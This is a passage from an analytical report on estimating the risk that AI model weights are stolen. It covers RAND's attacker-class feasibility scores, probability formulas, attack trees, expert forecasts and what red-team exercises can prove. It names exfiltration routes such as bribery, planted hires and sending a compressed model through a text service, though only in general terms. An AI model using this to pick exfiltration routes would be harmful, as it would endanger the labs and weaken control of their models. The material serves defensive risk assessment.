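Confidential review avoids some of these problems. Anthropic gave the unredacted version of its *Sabotage Risk Report*, a related document from February 2026, to an internal team whose job is to challenge such reports. It also planned to give that version to some outside reviewers, who would review it and comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it.

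Anthropic had one of its own models, Mythos 5, compare a draft of the August report with internal documents. According to the model's review, the company had completely redacted an important incident when it could have published a version without the sensitive details. A company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but removing only the sensitive details would also work for red-team results.

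For example, a company could disclose that it held two 12-week exercises last year, one starting from outside and one from a researcher's account. It could add that the second team copied out a full-sized dummy file, that defenders noticed after 19 days, and that the same team failed when it tried the route again after it was repaired. A thief would learn little from this about how to get in. A reviewer with access to the full report could confirm the figures, the scope and the testers' experience. Without that check, an exercise with weak testers or a narrow scope would produce the most reassuring disclosure.

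## How the risk of weight theft is estimated, and what a test adds to the estimate

Nobody can estimate the chance of weight theft by counting past cases, as insurers do for house fires. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025. Even if every theft came to light, AI companies would probably need decades of records to calculate a reliable rate.

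A count of zero known thefts puts only a loose upper limit on the risk. Suppose five companies have each held valuable weights for three years, or 15 company-years. If the yearly chance of theft at each company were above 18 per cent, the chance of no thefts in that time would be less than 5 per cent. So 18 per cent is a reasonable upper limit if every theft becomes public. If only one in four does, the limit rises to about 72 per cent.

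For attacks by states, the share that becomes public may be lower than one in four. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk from February 2024, the head of the research group Palisade compared leaked target lists from the US National Security Agency with publicly disclosed attacks. Attacks on most of the listed targets had never been made public. Estimates of the risk of weight theft therefore rely on experts' judgement, often combined with a model that splits the theft into steps.

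### RAND's feasibility scores

The most detailed estimates are in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report that defined the attacker classes OC1 to OC5. The report scores attack methods from 1 to 5 by their chance of success. A 1 means up to 20 per cent, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 per cent. The table gives six of the report's 38 methods.

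| Method | OC1 (amateurs) | OC2 (professional hackers) | OC3 (crime syndicates, insiders) | OC4 (leading state groups) | OC5 (top state priorities) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribery | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
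| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, six worked on information security for governments, six were prominent in the security industry, four were independent AI experts and two specialised in insider threats. They gave initial estimates, commented on draft scores, and then discussed the scores in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. A score may therefore reflect the views of only a few people.

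Some experts gave a range or a remark instead of a number, so RAND could not calculate a true average. Each score is instead RAND's rounded judgement of the experts' central view. RAND disregarded opinions that the evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that a method was infeasible for a class of attacker that had already used it. This rule probably raises scores more often than it lowers them, because records of past attacks can disprove a claim that a method is infeasible but not a claim that it is feasible.

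The 4 for bribery means the experts gave a crime syndicate a 60 to 80 per cent chance of succeeding with that method against a company that had only SL1 security, plus whatever particular defence the method was meant to beat. They counted a method as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker still needed other methods to finish the theft. The score is therefore not the chance that a syndicate steals the weights by bribing somebody.

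The chance of partial success can be much higher than the chance of theft. An amateur scores 3 on three of the 38 methods. If each gave a 50 per cent chance and the three were independent, an amateur who tried them all would make some progress 88 per cent of the time, but few amateurs would go on to steal the weights. Multiplying the scores for each step of an attack wouldn't give the chance of theft either, because each score already accounts for the attacker's ability to carry out any earlier attacks the method depends on.

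RAND scored OC3 on each method according to whichever member was best at it, so the scores are too high for most members. A disgruntled researcher and a ransomware gang, for example, may be given the same set of high scores, though neither could achieve them all alone.

These assumptions mostly make the scores too high for a company with strong security, but others make them too low. The scores cover a single operation, although a company may face many in a year. They leave out methods that security experts don't know about. The scores for states generally cover secret operations by a foreign country, not open action by a government against a company in its own country. The scores also describe what was feasible in 2024, before AI agents could do much of an attacker's work.

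The bands are also too wide for rare events. A score of 1 covers both a one-in-a-million chance and a 15 per cent chance. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is still negligible in the first case but about 80 per cent in the second.

### From one attempt to a year

If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and an attacker makes *n* independent attempts in a year, the chance of at least one theft is

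1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts in a year succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. To keep the yearly risk to 5 per cent, the company would have to limit the chance of success per attempt to about 0.5 per cent.

RAND defines its security levels by which attackers a system can "likely thwart", without giving a probability. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, Dean (2025) counts a company as reaching a level if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping one attempt by the matching class of attacker to steal the weights in under two months.

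A company that only just met this standard for OC4 would still face a 5 per cent risk of theft from each standard state operation. If the top cyber powers aimed just 14 of their 100 or more yearly operations at that company, theft would be more likely than not. So even if the ratings near SL3 reported for OpenAI and Anthropic are accurate, calculating a yearly risk from them would also require an estimate of the number of attempts.

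The formula can be badly wrong if the attempts are not independent. Suppose the 5 per cent figure arises because one company in 20 has a weakness that every attacker would find, while the other 19 have none. The yearly risk from ten attempts is then still 5 per cent. But if an attacker learns from each failure, so that the chance of success rises from 5 per cent by one percentage point each time, ten attempts give a 63 per cent chance of theft.

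### Attack trees

An attack tree is a diagram with the theft at the top and the ways of achieving it below. If the attacker must complete several steps, the analyst multiplies the steps' chances of success. If any one of several routes is enough, the analyst calculates the chance that all of them fail and subtracts it from 1, as in the ten-route example.

Estimates often go wrong when several routes share a step. Suppose an attacker has three independent ways to reach the weights, each with a 60 per cent chance of success. The attacker also has a 50 per cent chance of being able to defeat the company's limit on outgoing data. If the analyst counts the limit separately on each route, every route has a 30 per cent chance of success and the total chance of theft is 66 per cent. But the same limit applies to all three routes, and the attacker either can or can't defeat it. The attacker has a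 94 per cent chance of reaching the weights by at least one route and gets them out in half of those cases, so the correct chance of theft is 47 per cent.

A single branch of the tree, read alone, can also make theft seem more likely than it is. Brown and colleagues calculated an 83 per cent chance that an attacker could send out a compressed model through a text service if the attacker already controlled the server and could read the unencrypted weights. If an attacker has only a 5 per cent chance of getting that far, the chance of theft by this route is about 4 per cent.

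The main weakness of an attack tree is that it contains only routes the analyst has thought of. An exercise can reveal others. When testers find a copy of the weights on a forgotten server, for example, the analyst adds a branch and the estimated risk goes up, even though the actual risk has not changed. A company that judged exercises by whether its risk estimate fell would count this one as a failure.

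### Simulation from experts' ranges

Experts seldom know the inputs well enough to give a single number, so some models let them give ranges. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of attacks in which criminals or states use AI. Each model combines the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage. The models split the attack into steps from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods.

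For one scenario, nine security experts gave estimates with confidence ranges, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again, a procedure called a Delphi study. A Monte Carlo simulation then drew random values from the ranges many times and calculated the total risk for each draw, which shows how uncertain the total is. Murray and colleagues also had language models play the part of experts. The models' estimates of the chances of success were close to the humans', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower. Overall, the models' estimates were less uncertain.

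In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of the time than without AI. But Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The experts differed greatly in how confident they were and disagreed far more about quantities than about chances of success.

The same approach could be used to estimate the risk of weight theft. In this invented example, experts are 90 per cent sure that each input lies between its low and high values.

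| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that try to steal the weights in a year | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Attempts by each group | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 0.25% | 1% | 4% |

Multiplying the middle values (4 × 2 × 0.01) gives 0.08 thefts a year, or about an 8 per cent chance of at least one. If the inputs are independent and spread evenly on a logarithmic scale (so that half and double the middle value are equally likely), nine in ten simulated results fall between 1 and 47 per cent.

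Now suppose exercises established that each attempt had exactly a 1 per cent chance of success. The range would narrow only to between 2 and 31 per cent, because an exercise can't show how many groups will try. A company that wants a better estimate may learn more from a government briefing on who is targeting it than from another exercise. But an exercise can find weaknesses to repair.

Researchers can also ask experts for estimates that depend on something measurable. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a study in which researchers invited 20 experts on cybersecurity and AI to estimate how likely a cybercrime group would be to develop and deploy malware with help from a language model, depending on the hardest hacking task the model could solve. The baseline probability without a model was 25 per cent. The resulting curve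 is meant to show a trend, not precise probabilities.

A similar study could ask experts how likely a crime syndicate would be to steal the weights if an elite team had tried for 12 weeks and failed, and how likely if the team had succeeded. The difference between the answers would show how much the experts' estimates depend on the test result. No such study of weight theft seems to exist.

### Published forecasts

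In May 2026, traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, put the chance that Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would disclose the theft of model weights in a cyberattack by the end of the year at 41 per cent. Two apparently automated traders bet against this and estimated the chance at 18 per cent and about 25 per cent. One pointed out that a cyberattack has to succeed, the attacker has to take the weights in particular, and the company then has to disclose the theft.

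An announcement is much less likely than a theft. If thefts happened at random and companies announced one in four, a 41 per cent chance of an announcement would imply an 88 per cent chance of at least one theft, and an 18 per cent chance would imply 55 per cent. The market may also exclude some announced thefts, since an employee who takes the weights on a disk has arguably not carried out a cyberattack.

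Other forecasts draw on even fewer people. In September 2026, 14 forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site, gave a 7 per cent chance that anyone would confirm by the end of the year that the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in had also taken OpenAI's weights. Again, the forecast depends on disclosure as well as theft. A broader Metaculus question, about whether any leading company would lose a model's weights by the end of 2029, had only six forecasters in December 2024 and counts leaks as well as thefts.

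In Dean's scenario, China steals the weights of the leading American model in early 2027. He also polled people anonymously at AI security workshops and reports a "strong consensus" that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. He takes this as a sign that security is far from adequate. Attendees know the subject well, but they are probably more worried about it than other security experts.

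Dean's assumptions also show how much an estimate can depend on one uncertain input. He assumes about 0.5 per cent of American staff with access to the most important research secrets are already leaking them to China, which he considers roughly consistent with the share of spies in the Manhattan Project. In a group of 50, that gives a 22 per cent chance of at least one spy. Nevo's example assumed 2 per cent of employees were untrustworthy, which gave a 64 per cent chance of at least one untrustworthy employee. An untrustworthy employee may never steal anything, so the two figures are not quite equivalent, but a company could reasonably use either in an attack tree.

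No expert appears to have published an estimate of how much red-team exercises lower the chance of weight theft. Nevo and colleagues list outside red-teaming among eight urgent priorities for AI companies but do not estimate its effect. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank ways of improving AI security. Writing specifications for top-tier red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness but was not in the top ten for importance.

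These rankings suggest that the experts considered such specifications cheap for what they achieve, but the rankings don't show how much risk an exercise removes. Three of the paper's 12 authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI companies and could profit from the recommendation. The paper discloses this, and independent reviewers with no financial interest in the recommendations checked the paper for bias.

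### Learning about the risk without lowering it

A test can change the estimated risk without changing the actual risk. Suppose an assessor thinks a system is equally likely to be weak, with a 70 per cent chance of theft, or strong, with a 10 per cent chance, so the assessor's estimate is the average, 40 per cent. Testers as skilled as the expected attacker then make one attempt.

Testers fail against a weak system 30 per cent of the time and against a strong one 90 per cent of the time. If they fail, the chance that the system is weak drops from 50 per cent to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25 per cent. The chance of theft is 70 per cent for a weak system and 10 per cent for a strong one, so the estimated risk of theft becomes 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 10, or 25 per cent. If the testers succeed, the chance that the system is weak rises to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5 per cent, and the estimated risk of theft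 rises to 62.5 per cent.

The system is the same whether the simulated attack succeeds or fails. Before the test, the assessor sees a 40 per cent chance of success, which would raise the estimated risk of theft to 62.5 per cent, and a 60 per cent chance of failure, which would lower it to 25 per cent. The expected estimate after the test is therefore 0.4 × 62.5 + 0.6 × 25 = 40 per cent, the same as before it, so an assessor can't expect a test alone to lower the estimate on average. If a company promises in advance that an exercise will show its risk to be lower, it is planning either to fix weaknesses or to run an easy exercise.

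The actual risk falls when the company acts on the result. If every successful test led to repairs that made the system strong, the average chance of theft would fall from 40 per cent to 19 per cent (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 25). If the repairs worked only half the time, it would fall to about 30 per cent.

In this example, a company that fails the test and repairs its system properly ends up safer than one that passes. Its risk is 10 per cent, while the company that passed still has an estimated risk of 25 per cent because its system may be weak and the testers may have missed the way in. A customer or regulator who knew only the test results would probably prefer the company that passed, despite its higher risk.

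A company can also use the test result without repairing anything. Suppose it won't store a dangerous model on any system with an estimated risk of theft above 50 per cent. Without a test, it estimates the risk for one system at 40 per cent and stores the model there. With a test, it keeps the model off that system whenever the testers succeed, which lowers the average chance of theft from the system to 15 per cent. However, the testers succeed 40 per cent of the time, and the company then can't use the system for that model.

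### Why the choice of testers matters

A test result changes the estimate more when testers perform very differently against weak and strong systems. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calls this difference "discrimination" and argues that it matters more than how often testers succeed. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, writes about tests of AI models' behaviour, but the same mathematics applies to break-ins.

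The table starts from the same 40 per cent estimate and compares three teams.

| Testers | Success against a weak system | Success against a strong system | Estimate if they fail | Estimate if they succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As skilled as the attacker | 70% | 10% | 25% | 62.5% |
| Unskilled | 20% | 2% | 37% | 65% |
| Skilled, with a large head start | 95% | 90% | 30% | 41% |

A failed attempt by unskilled testers is little reassurance, because they would probably have failed even if security were weak. If they succeed, the company should be at least as worried as if an expert team had succeeded. Success by the team with the large head start is only slight evidence of weak security, because that team would have beaten almost any system.

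An exercise meant to find faults needs different conditions from one meant to estimate the chance of theft. A company that wants to find as many faults as possible should give its testers the code, an employee's password and plenty of time, as RAND recommends at SL3. But if it wants to estimate the chance of theft by a crime syndicate, it should give them only what a syndicate would have. A company that runs only the first kind of exercise may fix many faults and still be unable to say how likely a theft is.

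A few well-matched exercises can be more informative than many weak tests. In one of Kaur's examples, a single failed attempt by a highly discriminating procedure provides as much evidence as about 4,400 harmless answers to standard test questions about a rare harm. Automated network scans help find known faults, but thousands of clean scans may reveal little about whether a skilled team could steal the weights.

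### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a company has held five exercises and the testers have never got the dummy file out. If the true chance of theft per attempt were 45 per cent, the testers would fail five times in a row about 5 per cent of the time (0.55^5). A higher chance would make five failures even less likely, so 45 per cent is the 95 per cent upper bound, meaning the highest chance of theft still reasonably consistent with the record.

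For *n* failed attempts, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Kaur credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising this approach in 1983. When *n* is above about 20, 3/*n* is a good approximation.

| Failed exercises in a row | Upper bound for one attempt | Upper bound for ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 45% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 20 | 14% | 78% |
| 59 | 5% | 40% |
| 299 | 1% | 10% |

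A company needs 59 exercises without a successful theft to bring the upper bound on the risk from one attempt down to 5 per cent. At two exercises a year, that would take almost 30 years, and ten real attempts could still carry a 40 per cent risk of theft.

The company can't reach 59 faster by counting each password guess as a separate attempt. All the guesses in one exercise come from the same team, following the same plan in the same few weeks, so the exercise is closer to a single attempt. Five exercises by one team may provide less evidence than five by different teams, because a team that overlooks a route once will often overlook it again.

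A best guess at the risk is different from an upper bound. The assessor in the weak-or-strong example would estimate the risk at about 10 per cent after five failures, but only because that assessor had ruled out every chance except 10 and 70 per cent from the start. An assessor who began by treating all chances from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely would estimate it at 14 per cent. Anyone who publishes such an estimate should also publish the starting assumptions, since they can matter as much as the tests.

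These figures apply only to attackers like the testers. Fifty-nine failures by teams imitating a crime syndicate would be very weak evidence that a state would also fail. RAND's score for getting an agent hired, for example, rises from 1 for crime syndicates (OC3) to 5 for the most capable states (OC5). The figures also assume that the system and the attackers' tools stay the same. If the company opens a new data centre, or criminals get access to a much better AI model, some of the earlier results no longer apply.

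One successful theft in a test can be more informative than many failed attempts, because no number of failures can prove that theft is impossible. If testers copy out a full-sized dummy file under realistic conditions, and can do it again, the company knows that theft is possible.

### Estimating the weaknesses nobody found

The two-team comparison described earlier, which estimates how many weaknesses both teams missed, is less accurate than it may seem. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

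Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses and the other finds 15, of which six are the same. The estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the number of shared findings:

20 × 15 / 6 = 50

Together the teams have found 29 different weaknesses (20 + 15 − 6), so about 21 remain unseen. With ten shared findings, as in the earlier example, only five would remain. The more the teams' findings overlap, the fewer weaknesses seem to be left.

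Similar teams make the estimate too low. Testers who trained together and use the same tools will find the same weaknesses, so their findings overlap even if many other weaknesses remain. The estimate is also too low when some weaknesses are easier to find than others. Suppose a system has 100 weaknesses, of which 40 are easy to find and 60 are hard, and each of two teams finds half of the easy ones and 5 per cent of the hard ones. On average, each team finds 23, and about 10 of these are found by both. The formula gives a total of about 52. The teams have found about 36 between them, so the company would think 16 were left when there were really 64.

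Those 64 are also mostly the hard ones, which a leading state is much more likely to find than a criminal is. The method is therefore least reliable for the attackers that companies most need an estimate for.

Choosing teams with different skills reduces this error, but teams that differ too much can cause the opposite error. If one team tests only the buildings and the other only the cloud servers, their findings will barely overlap, and the formula will give an enormous estimate of the number of unseen weaknesses. Both teams should have the same scope and be free to choose their own methods.

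The estimate is also imprecise when the numbers are small. If the teams had shared four findings instead of six, the estimated total would be 75, and if they had shared nine, it would be 33. The estimate also depends on what the company counts as the same finding. For example, two servers with the same default password could be one weakness or two.

To turn the count into an estimate of risk, the company must estimate how dangerous each weakness is. If each gave an attacker an independent 1 per cent chance of stealing the weights in a year, 50 weaknesses would give a 39 per cent chance of theft. Fixing the 29 that the teams found would lower that chance to 19 per cent. But if the teams were too similar and 42 weaknesses remained instead of 21, the chance after the repairs would be 34 per cent.
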